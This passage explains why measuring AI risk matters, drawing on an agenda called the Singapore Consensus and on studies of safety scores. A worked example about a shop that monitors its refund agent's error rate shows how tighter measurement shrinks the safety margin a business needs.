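All these approaches depend on the quality of their measurements. The *Singapore Consensus* therefore calls for research on the metrology of AI risk, meaning the science of measuring it. It finds that current methods generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Methods from insurance work well for harm with a clear price, but can miss harm that arises when several risks interact. Better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. For example, a shop that knows its reviewers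 catch between 78% and 82% of errors can plan for a loss of €2,200 a month, while one that knows only that they catch between 50% and 95% has to allow for €5,000.

The consensus document is an agenda, so it contains no results of its own. Some of the work on that agenda has begun. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment separates the effect of the scoring method from that of the questions. Wang and colleagues compare safety scores with behaviour in other tests, which they acknowledge are stand-ins for real-world harm. The next step would be to record the scores of many systems before release, then measure how much each system is used and the harm it causes.

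A company can do this on a small scale. The shop could record its agent's scores each week and have an employee recheck a random sample of refunds to estimate how many errors the reviewers missed. With about 40 missed errors a month, it might learn within a year or two which scores rise and fall with its losses. It would probably have no customer file leaks to compare with the scores.
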